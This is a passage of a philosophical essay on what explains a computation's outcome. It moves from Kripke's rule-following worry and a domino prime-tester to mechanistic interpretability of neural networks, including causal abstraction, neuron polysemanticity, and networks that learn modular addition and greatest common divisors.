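Kripke objects to the natural answer, which is that the calculator *would* give the product of any two numbers if it had enough memory and never broke down. He argues that "breaking down" is not a physical notion, since it means failing to do what the machine is supposed to do. *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (Buechner, 2011) describes the resulting circle. We have to ignore a machine's breakdowns to know which function it computes, but we can't identify the breakdowns until we know the function.

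Suppose someone glues the junction on the loop for 11 so that it can never send a signal. The result could be described as a broken nine-loop machine or as a working eight-loop machine. An inspection would show that a domino doesn't move, but not that it ought to. Even the undamaged machine can be described in two ways. We have been treating it as a prime tester with a limited range, but it could also be called a perfect detector of nine particular factors. The second description fits its behaviour better because it accounts for both 841, which the machine passes, and 7, which it fails because 7 divides itself.

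Kripke's argument concerns what a machine is *supposed* to do. To explain why the domino stays upright, we need to know how the pieces behave in their present condition, including whether each loop would send a signal if its number divided the row, but not how they ought to behave. Burgess notes that "malfunctioning, if considered as an implementation of this program" arguably does express a physical property. The problem arises only when we ask which program is the right one. *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, a reply to Kripke, goes further and argues that the standard account of computing a function avoids the circularity altogether.

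The glued junction would not have fired in the run with 641, so the glue changes nothing that happens in that run. It does change the explanation. The damaged machine would pass 649, so its divisor stretch now stays up for 641 because none of eight numbers divides 641, and "because 641 is prime" has become too specific. An explanation has to say what the outcome depends on, and with the glue in place the outcome no longer depends on whether 11 divides the row.

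David Deutsch holds that the laws of physics alone determine what computers can compute. Timpson (2004), in *Quantum Information Theory and The Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, objects that physics determines only which physical states can follow which, and that mathematics determines whether the sequence is a computation, and of what. Different laws of physics might have prevented dominoes from falling, but none could have let a working prime tester find a divisor of 641, because nothing would count as finding one. Kripke would add that mathematics doesn't determine which function the dominoes compute either, since multiplication and nultiplication are equally good mathematics.

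### Is the builder's plan the real explanation?

As Kripke recognised, the designer's intentions usually settle what a machine computes. We would have no intentions to consult only if the machine had fallen from the sky. Searle makes design the basis of all explanations by program. If we already know that someone programmed a computer, he says, we can explain its behaviour by referring to that person's intentions. He compares this to explaining why a book opens with a remark about happy families by saying that it is *Anna Karenina*. On this view, "because 641 is prime" is short for "because somebody built this to leave that domino standing for primes".

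A full explanation includes the builder. Almost no arrangement of dominoes responds to divisors, and this one does because she wanted it to. The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished *triggering* causes, which set off an event, from *structuring* causes, which explain why a system is arranged so that one event leads to another. The push on the first domino is a triggering cause, and the builder's work is a structuring cause.

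But her plan can't replace the primality of 641 in the explanation. She may never have thought about 641 at all, and her plan was the same for 649, so it doesn't explain why the domino stays up for one and falls for the other. The plan also doesn't guarantee the layout, as the hurried builder with four loops shows. And once the layout is in place, it no longer matters how it got there. If an earthquake had somehow thrown the dominoes into the nine-loop layout, the divisor stretch would still have stood for 641, for the same reason.

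Suppose a cheat looks up 641 in a table of primes, finds it, and glues the domino upright before the audience arrives. Her intention then explains why that domino stays up, and the primality of 641 matters only because it is the reason the table lists the number. In Hofstadter's machine, by contrast, nobody has to know the answer beforehand.

### The soprano and the glass

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske described a soprano whose singing shatters a glass. Her words mean something, but the glass breaks because of the pitch and loudness of the sound. It would have broken even if the words had meant something else, or nothing. Dretske meant the example as a warning to philosophers of mind. He thought that materialists have a hard time explaining how mental states affect behaviour (Dretske 2004). In a passage quoted in *It Is What You Think*, he says that an event may have both a meaning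 and physical effects without the meaning helping to explain the effects.

The row's primality is like the soprano's pitch, because it affects which dominoes fall, whatever anybody takes the row to mean. If eight dominoes are added to a row of 641, the divisor stretch falls because the new total is not prime. A reductionist could liken primality to the soprano's words instead, since the dominoes push one another and we read arithmetic into the result. That is true only of the verdict. If everyone agreed tomorrow that an upright divisor stretch means "composite", the same domino would stay up.

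The binary machine is a harder case because its input is only a pattern of ten signals, which stands for the composite number 517 if we read it from right to left. If the input's primality depended on the direction in which we read the pattern, it would be like the words after all.

The choice affects what we call the input, but not how the machine responds to it. In the part of the machine that divides by 11, changing the leftmost digit from 0 to 1 raises the final remainder by 6 (or lowers it by 5, if the count passes 11 and starts again), because 512 leaves remainder 6 on division by 11. Changing the rightmost digit from 0 to 1 raises it by only 1. A mechanic who had never heard of binary numbers could discover this by switching digits on and off, and could work out from all nine dividing parts that the leftmost digit acts as 512 and the rightmost as 1. Other labels are possible, but anyone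 who reads the digits backwards will find that the machine passes "517", which is not prime, and will have to explain why. So even here "the input was prime" can describe something the machine responds to, although it takes more work to see what that is.

The arithmetical claim that 641 is prime is more like the law of acoustics that connects a certain pitch with a broken glass than like the soprano's words or pitch. The soprano could have sung a lower note, and the builder could have laid a longer row, but nobody could have made 641 composite. The comparison with the law is imperfect, because the law might have been different.

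## When does an algorithm explain what a neural network does?

Nobody writes the algorithm that a trained neural network follows. Engineers choose only the network's general plan, which consists of layers of simple units called neurons, joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights, adds the results, and converts the total into another number, called its activation. During training, a program runs the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights, of which there may be billions, to reduce the errors. To learn how the trained network gets its answers, a researcher has to propose an algorithm and test it, because there is no builder's layout to consult.

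A complete list of a network's weights and activations is like the domino-by-domino history. The weights correspond to the layout and the activations to the record of which pieces fell. With both, anyone can recalculate every step of a run, but the list doesn't show which details mattered or what the network would do with other inputs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) asks what would be left to explain if scientists could record and alter anything they liked in a living brain. Researchers already have nearly that kind of access to artificial networks, but they have yet to explain most of what those networks do.

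### Copying part of one run into another

Suppose a network has learned to add three whole numbers, *X*, *Y* and *Z*, each from 0 to 9. One hypothesis is that it first works out an intermediate sum, *S* = *X* + *Y*, and then adds *Z*. Correct answers don't support this hypothesis over its rivals, because a network that started with *Y* + *Z* would give the same ones. Researchers test such hypotheses with an *interchange intervention*:

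1. Run the network on a base input, say 2, 3 and 4. It answers 9.
2. Run it on a second input, say 6, 1 and 7. It answers 14.
3. Choose a group of neurons that might hold *S*, and record their activations in the second run.
4. Run the base input again, but overwrite those neurons with the recorded activations and let the later layers carry on from there.
5. Compare the answer with what the algorithm predicts. Copying *S* changes it from 5 to 7, while *Z* is still 4, so the answer should be 11.

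The table shows what would happen if the neurons held something else.

| What the copied neurons hold | Answer after copying |
|---|---|
| nothing that affects the answer | 9 |
| *X* | 13 |
| *Y* | 7 |
| *Z* | 12 |
| *X* + *Y* | 11 |
| *Y* + *Z* | 10 |
| *X* + *Z* | 16 |
| *X* + *Y* + *Z* | 14 |

Neither run gave 11 on its own, so getting 11 is good evidence for the hypothesis. The match could still be luck, so researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs. The proportion of answers that match the prediction is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

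The same test works on the domino computer. If a mechanic copies the final position of the wave on the loop for 11 from the 649 run into the 641 run, the junction fires and the divisor stretch falls, even though the row still has 641 dominoes. Copying the wave's position on the loop for 7 changes nothing, because that wave ends partway through a lap in both runs. This confirms that whether the divisor stretch falls depends on the remainders.

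### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues use the theory of *causal abstraction* to say exactly what such tests are tests of. They represent both the network and the algorithm as causal models, like the ones Halpern uses. Call the network *L*, for low-level, and the algorithm *H*, for high-level. Two translations connect them: τ turns states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The two models match if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

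τ(Run(*L* after *i*)) = Run(*H* after ω(*i*)).

"Run" means working out the values of all the variables. According to the equation, we get the same values whether we intervene on the network and then translate the result, or translate the intervention and then run the algorithm. In the example, the left side is the network's answer after we copy the neurons, and the right side is the algorithm's answer after we set *S* to 7.

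In the simplest case, a *constructive abstraction*, each of the algorithm's variables has its own separate group of neurons. Trained networks are rarely organized this way. Suppose our network has two middle neurons, with activations *A* = *S* + 3*Z* and *B* = *S* − *Z*, and its answer is half their total. In the base run *A* is 17 and *B* is 1, and in the second run they are 28 and 0. Copying only *A* from the second run into the base run gives the answer 14.5, and copying only *B* gives 8.5. Neither neuron holds *S*, because replacing *S* alone would give 11.

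But (*A* + 3*B*)/4 always equals *S*, and (*A* − *B*)/4 always equals *Z*. We can therefore describe the two neurons by *S* and *Z* instead, change *S* to 7 while leaving *Z* at 4, and convert back to get *A* = 19 and *B* = 3. Half their sum is 11, as predicted. Geiger and colleagues call a one-to-one redescription like this a *translation*. In their view, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some suitable translation of the system. They leave open which translations are suitable, and much of the later argument is about that.

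A real example comes from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the pictures match in both pairs or in neither. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this task, but pigeons have not shown that they can, and some researchers thought that neural networks could never generalise it properly. A trained network did, and experimenters then looked inside it for the obvious algorithm, which compares the pictures in each pair and then checks whether the two results agree. No separate groups of neurons held the results of the first two comparisons, but the algorithm did match the network after a rotation, which is a redescription much like the one for *A* and *B*.

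### What if any redescription is allowed?

The redescriptions so far have been *linear*, meaning each new quantity is a weighted sum of the old ones, but the definition doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under a few mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it unless redescriptions are restricted in some such way. This revives Putnam's argument about the rock, and the requirement of separate parts doesn't block this version.

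An invented adding network shows how it can happen. Its two middle neurons hold *P* = *X* and *Q* = *Y* + *Z* + *Y*/1000, and it rounds *P* + *Q* to the nearest whole number, so it adds *Y* and *Z* first. In the base run *P* is 2 and *Q* is 7.003, and in the second run they are 6 and 8.001. The thousandths give *Y*, and from *Y* we can work out *Z*, so a nonlinear redescription can recover all three inputs. We can then take *X* and *Y* from the second run, keep *Z* from the base run, and put the neurons into the state they would have had for *X* = 6, *Y* = 1 and *Z* = 4. That makes *P* 6 and *Q* 5.001, so the network answers 11. The network will pass every such test for the algorithm that adds *X* and *Y* first, although it never adds them first. No linear redescription could do this, because any weighted sum of *P* and *Q* that includes *Y* includes almost as much of *Z*.

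Sutter and colleagues make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite strings of text can.
2. No two inputs put any layer into the same state.
3. Every layer has some state that would lead to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to fit the algorithm's steps.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The thousandths make the second assumption true of the invented network. Without them, the inputs 2, 3, 4 and 2, 4, 3 would produce the same state, though *X* + *Y* is 5 for the first and 6 for the second, so no redescription of the state could recover *X* + *Y*. Large networks seem to nearly satisfy the assumption, since their activations usually preserve faint traces of almost everything in the input.

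The theorem shows only that a suitable redescription exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to find some by training a second network to do the redescribing. They began with the matching-pairs task and a small three-layer network. With linear redescriptions, the accuracy of the obvious algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network made its comparisons. With non-linear ones, the accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so that apparent evidence disappeared. The same algorithm scored over 80 percent even on an untrained network with random weights.

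They then tested language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million weights, on sentences like "Anna and Ben found a coin, and Ben gave it to", where the right continuation is "Anna". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the models with 160 million weights or more learned the task. Yet the algorithm matched untrained models of every size perfectly when the tests allowed non-linear redescriptions. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because its fifth assumption rules out networks that can't do the task. An algorithm can't explain how a network solves a problem that the network doesn't solve, so a perfect score on these tests is not enough for an explanation.

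Linear redescriptions did better in this respect. In the largest model, their accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues admit that this makes linearity attractive but say they can't justify the preference formally. Linear redescriptions sometimes scored higher than the network itself, which suggests that they too can supply some of the answer. Requiring linearity would also miss any variable that a network encodes nonlinearly, as some small networks trained to repeat sequences appear to do. More complicated redescriptions could capture such variables, but researchers who allow them risk finding whatever they were looking for.

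### From matching to explaining

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They agree that a network implements every algorithm that matches it under some redescription, however contrived, because someone who knows the redescription can control the network by setting the algorithm's variables one at a time and get the predicted answers. But they think some claims of this kind, though true, explain little. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do with inputs we haven't tried.

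Their example is a child who has learned the matching task with shapes and faces. If she compares each pair and then compares the results, she should also manage shapes and arrows, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, she was using a narrower method. They report similar evidence from language models that judge whether a price lies between two others. Researchers looked for the proposed algorithm's variables inside a model, allowing only linear redescriptions. Finding them helped predict whether the model would still answer correctly when the currency changed to Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

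A result from Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. When they tested their redescriptions on sentences with names that had not appeared in training, accuracy was low, so the perfect scores came partly from memorising what to do with particular names. Geiger and colleagues also emphasise how hard it was to find the redescriptions, but that is true of only some algorithms. An algorithm that copied the first picture and compared everything at the end stayed near 50 percent, about what guessing would give, whereas the obvious algorithm was easy to match.

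We can test the invented adding network further by rounding *Q* to a whole number before it reaches the last layer. Every answer is still correct, but the redescription can no longer recover *Y*. The wrong algorithm therefore matches the network only by using the thousandths. In Woodward's terms, these are conditionally irrelevant to the result, because changing them makes no difference once we fix the whole-number part of *Q*. An algorithm explains more when it relies on details that affect the network's answers. This test is easy to apply to two neurons but much harder to apply to billions of weights, where nobody knows in advance which traces to remove.

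Networks that make occasional mistakes raise another difficulty. Suppose a network matches the obvious algorithm except that it treats one pair of different pictures as the same. We could say that it follows the obvious algorithm but misrepresents that pair, or that it perfectly follows a slightly odder algorithm with an exception built in. This is like choosing whether to call a domino machine a broken nine-loop machine or a working eight-loop one. Geiger and colleagues point out that, strictly speaking, the network implements the odder algorithm. They think the simpler one may still be more explanatory, for instance if further training tends to correct the mistake. The simpler algorithm would then better predict what the network will do next, but we would still need the exception to explain the mistaken answer.

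### Too many explanations

Even without exotic redescriptions, one network can pass the tests for many different algorithms. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that the possibilities could be checked exhaustively. Their first example computes XOR, a function of two inputs that gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in more than one way. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. Both always give the right answer, but their intermediate steps differ.

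The network had two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still compute XOR after everything else has been removed, and for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logical steps. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 explanations. They then started with two algorithms instead, and used interchange interventions to look for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

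As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. No network had exactly one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2 percent did by the second. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. A larger network that learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

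Not all of these explanations compete. If a circuit still works after the rest of the network is removed, it can compute XOR, but the whole network may not rely on it. Several circuits may also do the same job side by side. With 650 dominoes in the row, for example, three loops find a divisor, so an explanation that named only one of them would describe a real mechanism but be incomplete.

The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, since they come from interventions on the complete network. Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that if an explanation only has to help us predict and control the network, then two that do this equally well are both acceptable, much as physicists use two mathematical formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions. That reply is reasonable for an engineer but less satisfying for someone who wants to know which intermediate steps the network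 actually takes, because the two algorithms involve different steps. Choosing the simplest explanation would not settle the matter either, since many are equally simple and a small difference in size is a poor reason to reject one. Méloux and colleagues also suggest a better remedy, which is to require an explanation to account for everything it leaves out.

Toy networks differ greatly from large language models, and the problem may shrink with scale, but this would need to be shown. A researcher who finds one algorithm that fits a large model usually hasn't checked, and can't check, the other candidates.

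### Does each neuron have one job?

These difficulties would be smaller if researchers knew in advance which parts of a network to treat as its variables. For years, most researchers thought single neurons, the obvious candidates, were the wrong choice. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding because many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained additional networks to separate the concepts before trying to explain the original network.

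In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who had helped to establish the older view, argued against it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of these halves have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He thinks that most apparent mixtures arise when a neuron's job expands from a starting point. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a story in MIT Technology Review, reports his view that the cat and car neuron responded to a V shape found in both.

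Cammarata presents all this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. This is a serious qualification because an ingenious person can find a description for almost any list. A list of things that activate a neuron may, like the prime row lengths, look arbitrary until someone finds the right description. But a description is justified only if it predicts something, and the same test applies to a redescription of a network's activations.

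His colleagues tried to test this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron studied in another Qwen model. From a description alone, a second model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, though the passages used for comparison were random text, which is fairly easy to rule out. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired. They still say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

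In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by looking at how neurons affect a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron is active both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to produce "John". They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the sampled cases.

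The first domino of the divisor stretch is similar. It seems to have nine functions, one for each trial divisor, if we describe it by what knocks it over. If we describe it by what its fall causes, it has only one, which is to signal a divisor.

Critics doubt that readable neurons are enough to understand a network. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford thinks that Cammarata's essay offers little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) tested one of the claims on 23 open models. Tigges and colleagues had found that switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the parts they tested increased the model's prediction error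 by only 2.9 percent. Allowing the same increase, inneratom-ai found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each word or piece of a word, but a larger number. An explanation that has to mention all of these neurons therefore gets longer as models grow. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

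If most neurons have one main job, researchers have good reason to try individual neurons before more elaborate redescriptions, and the trick with the thousandths becomes much harder to do. But someone could know each neuron's job without knowing the algorithm. A visitor could learn what every junction in the domino computer indicates and still not notice that nine trial divisors are enough for every row up to 840. An algorithm's variables may also be spread over many neurons, even if each neuron is readable by itself. Shone and Dunlap found this with facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required altering many neurons, although most of those neurons were related to the fact.

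So the right level of explanation depends on the question. In a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that single neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and were generally better than a keyword search at detecting harmful text. Neither task requires knowing the whole algorithm. But to explain why the network in the matching task gives the right answer for new pictures, we have to mention the two comparisons, which became visible only after a rotation.

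### What no amount of training could change

All the explanations above are causal, since they describe what would happen if someone changed part of the network. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose objections to counterpossibles came up earlier, argues in *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI* (2019) that AI decisions also have non-causal, mathematical explanations. She imagines an algorithm that rejects a job applicant called Nora. One can explain the rejection by naming the features of Nora's application that led to it. But Kasirzadeh thinks a full explanation also includes the mathematics by which the algorithm represents applicants and learns from examples, such as the rules of statistics and the theorems behind its training method. She compares these with the fact that 3 does not divide 23 in the strawberry example, and in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*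 (2021) she grouped them under "design explanations".

Some of what she includes could have been different. For example, the designers chose how to measure errors during training, and Nora might have got the job if they had chosen a different measure. That choice is a cause of the outcome, like the domino builder's choice of layout. Lange's example of the charged wire also shows that an explanation can use a theorem and still be causal.

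Her other example, a program that draws up schedules for nurses, is more promising. If only one schedule meets all the requirements at the lowest cost, every correct program will produce it, whatever steps the program takes. The mathematics explains why these programs produce the same schedule, just as the primality of 641 explains why two differently built domino machines give the same result. Nora's case is weaker, because training a network usually isn't guaranteed to find the best possible weights, and training it again might have produced a network that accepted her.

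Mathematics can explain more when it rules something out. Méloux and colleagues mention the well-known fact that a network needs a hidden layer to compute XOR. Suppose someone tries to train a network without a hidden layer to do this. The network multiplies its two inputs by weights *a* and *b*, adds the results, and answers 1 if the total is more than a threshold *t*. When both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the answer should be 0, so *t* can't be negative. When only one input is 1, the answer should be 1, so *a* and *b* must each be more than *t*. Then *a* + *b* is more than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the network wrongly answers 1 when both inputs are 1. It will fail however many examples it gets and whatever weights it starts with, for the same kind of reason that the mother can't share out her strawberries.

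## What explains the answers of networks that do arithmetic?

Networks trained on arithmetic are the closest real counterparts of the domino computer. Both take in numbers and produce a right or wrong answer through a long chain of simple steps. But nobody designed the steps a trained network uses, so we can't tell from a correct answer whether a fact about numbers explains it. Researchers have determined whether one does for some of these networks.

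### Adding by rotation

The best-studied task is *modular addition*, which means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. Clocks use a modulus of 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

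They concluded that the network adds much as a clock does, but with several hands. Each hand has a *frequency*, the number of full turns it makes as the number it represents goes from 0 to 113. This network used five hands, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It stored each hand's position as a sine and a cosine, which together locate a point on a circle.

Take 100 + 50, which is 150 and leaves 37. On the hand with frequency 14, each unit is worth 14/113 of a turn.

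1. The number 100 is worth 1,400/113 turns, which is 12 whole turns and 44/113 of another.
2. The number 50 is worth 700/113 turns, which is 6 whole turns and 22/113 of another.
3. Together they leave the hand at 66/113 of a turn.
4. The number 37 is worth 518/113 turns, which is 4 whole turns and 66/113 of another, so it puts the hand in the same place.

The network then scores each of the 113 possible answers by how close its position is to the hand's. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for opposite positions. One hand is not enough to separate the answers clearly, because on this one 45 is only 1/113 of a turn from 37. The table shows the sum of the scores from all five hands, weighted equally, which is roughly how the network combines them.

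| Possible answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 53, which ties with 21.

A mathematical fact explains why this method works. 113 equals a whole number of turns on every hand, so subtracting 113 from the sum doesn't change the hand's position. The network's activations only approximate sines and cosines, so arithmetic doesn't strictly guarantee the result. But the score for 37 is 2.4 above the next highest, so it would still be the highest if every score were off by less than 1.2.

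Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output increased the network's errors. Removing everything except those five reduced its error measure by 70 percent, so the rest had been mostly noise. When they deleted the sines and cosines of the five frequencies from the neurons' activity, the network did worse than it would have by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

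During roughly the first 1,400 rounds of training, the network memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies. The rotation mechanism then formed gradually, and the network started to get new pairs right only after about 9,400 rounds. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*. If 100 and 50 were a training pair, the network would have answered 37 both after 1,400 rounds and after 14,000, but rotation explains only the later answer.

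The mathematics also doesn't explain why the network found this method. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied simpler networks and showed that frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and that which one wins depends on the neuron's random initial weights. But training does not always lead to a single frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) proved that a single neuron trained on such sums can stop responding to any input, with its weights then staying spread evenly over all frequencies. This doesn't mean that large networks often fail, since one neuron could never learn the whole task. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not discover rotation just because rotation could solve the task, and looks for the reason it does in the statistics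 of the training examples.

### Clocks, pizzas and a common description

A small change in a network's design seemed to produce a different algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes networks trained to add modulo 59. Some appeared to add angles, a method the paper calls the *clock*. Others took the point halfway between the two numbers' positions on the circle and computed the answer from the direction of that midpoint. The paper calls this method the *pizza*, because each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices.

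A weakness in the pizza method makes it detectable. On a 12-hour face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. A pizza network should therefore be less confident when its two numbers are nearly opposite, while a clock network's confidence shouldn't depend on how far apart they are. In one network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75 percent for the clock formula. The network used several circles, which compensates for the weakness because different pairs are opposite on each circle. When the researchers left it only one circle, it got 33 percent of the sums right, and with three circles it got 91 percent.

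*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm, the *approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem*. The ordinary theorem identifies a number by its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 on division by 7 and 10 on division by 13 is 10. Similarly, each frequency in the network narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only the right answer belongs to every group. In the table above, the hand with frequency 14 barely distinguishes 45 from 37, but the hand with frequency 35 rules 45 out.

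Though loose, this description predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, which makes it more specific than saying that the network works by elimination. McCracken and colleagues found that the prediction held for clocks, pizzas and simpler networks over a wide range of moduli.

Several of the same researchers later went further and denied that the supposed clock networks use the clock method. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of trained networks, as well as models that Zhong and colleagues had published. They found that the clock networks begin by adding the two points on the circle, just as the pizza networks do. The remaining differences between the two kinds were statistically detectable but tiny. They think the clock method is possible in theory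 but doesn't arise naturally. If they are right, the 2023 account was wrong about how the network combines its two inputs, but the evidence that it depends on a few frequencies still stands. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports similar patterns in a very different network, an image generator that learned modular addition from pictures.

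Which side of this dispute is right matters little for the bystander's kind of question. The direction of a midpoint depends on the sum of the two angles, so both methods work for the same reason, which is that the modulus corresponds to a whole number of turns. But predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing which method it uses.

### When it matters that 113 is prime

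Both 113 and 59 are prime, but that is a poor explanation of why the networks add correctly. McCracken and colleagues found that networks learn to add just as well with composite moduli. With a prime modulus, every hand gives each number its own position. If the modulus were 112, the hand with frequency 14 would have only eight positions for all 112 numbers, but the other hands can make up for that.

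In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained the same type of network to multiply modulo 113. Earlier researchers had looked for a few key frequencies in such networks and found all the frequencies mixed together. Nguyen found the pattern by putting the numbers in a different order. The new order starts with 1, and each number after that is the previous one multiplied by 3, keeping only the remainder on division by 113. The sequence begins 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 17 and reaches every number from 1 to 112 before it repeats. Each of these numbers is therefore a power of 3 modulo 113, so two of them can be multiplied by adding their exponents. For example, 17 is 3⁵ and 7 is 3⁸, so their product is 3¹³, which is 6. Multiplying directly gives the same result, since 7 × 17 is 119, which leaves a remainder of 6.

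With the numbers in this order, 496 of the network's 512 neurons mostly followed a single frequency, compared with none in the usual order. The network apparently turns multiplication into addition and then adds by rotation.

This is possible because 113 is prime. If the modulus were 15, no such ordering of the numbers from 1 to 14 could exist, because 3 × 5 leaves a remainder of 0, which is not one of those numbers. The primality of 113 explains why there was a rotation for the network to learn, but not why training produced it. In about one run in five, with other random starting weights, the mechanism did not appear. Nguyen's evidence is also weaker than that of Nanda and colleagues, because it consists of patterns in the weights and activations, without tests that remove the frequencies.

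Number theory fixed the reordering in advance, and Nguyen did not adjust it to match the network. This matters because this sort of redescription can make almost any algorithm seem to fit a network. With the reordering already fixed, finding such a clean pattern would be a remarkable coincidence if the network were doing something else.

### Mistakes that come from the number base

In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) explained a network's wrong answers as well as its right ones. He trained transformers to find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers, which is the largest number that divides both. He wrote the inputs as strings of digits and varied the base. In base 10, the digits count ones, tens and hundreds, while in base 30 they count ones, thirties and nine-hundreds.

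| Base | Prime factors | GCDs from 1 to 100 it got right | Random pairs it got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 81.6% |
| 10 | 2, 5 | 13 | 84.7% |
| 11 | 11 | 2 | 61.8% |
| 30 | 2, 3, 5 | 27 | 94.7% |
| 31 | 31 | 2 | 61.3% |
| 420 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 38 | 96.8% |

The scores for random pairs are less impressive than they look, because about 61 percent of random pairs have no common divisor except 1. A network that always answered 1 would score about as well as the network for base 31.

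Charton found that each network in effect had a list of divisors and answered with the largest one that divides both inputs. In base 10, the list contained 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 5, 25, and each of these powers of 2 multiplied by 5 or 25. Given 30 and 45, whose greatest common divisor (GCD) is 15, this network should answer 5, because 5 is the largest divisor of 15 on its list. In his tests, the networks gave nearly all pairs with the same GCD the same answer, the one this rule predicts.

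The last digits explain this. Since 2 and 5 divide 10, they also divide every multiple of 10, so only the last digit affects whether they divide a number. Similarly, the last two digits determine whether 4 and 25 divide it. But 3 doesn't divide 10, so you can't tell from the last digit alone whether 3 divides a number.

A correct answer can therefore be misleading. The base-10 network is expected to answer 1 for 641 and 649, which is correct, but also for 21 and 49, whose greatest common divisor is 7. The primality of 641 guarantees the answer for the first pair but doesn't explain it, as with the four-loop domino machine.

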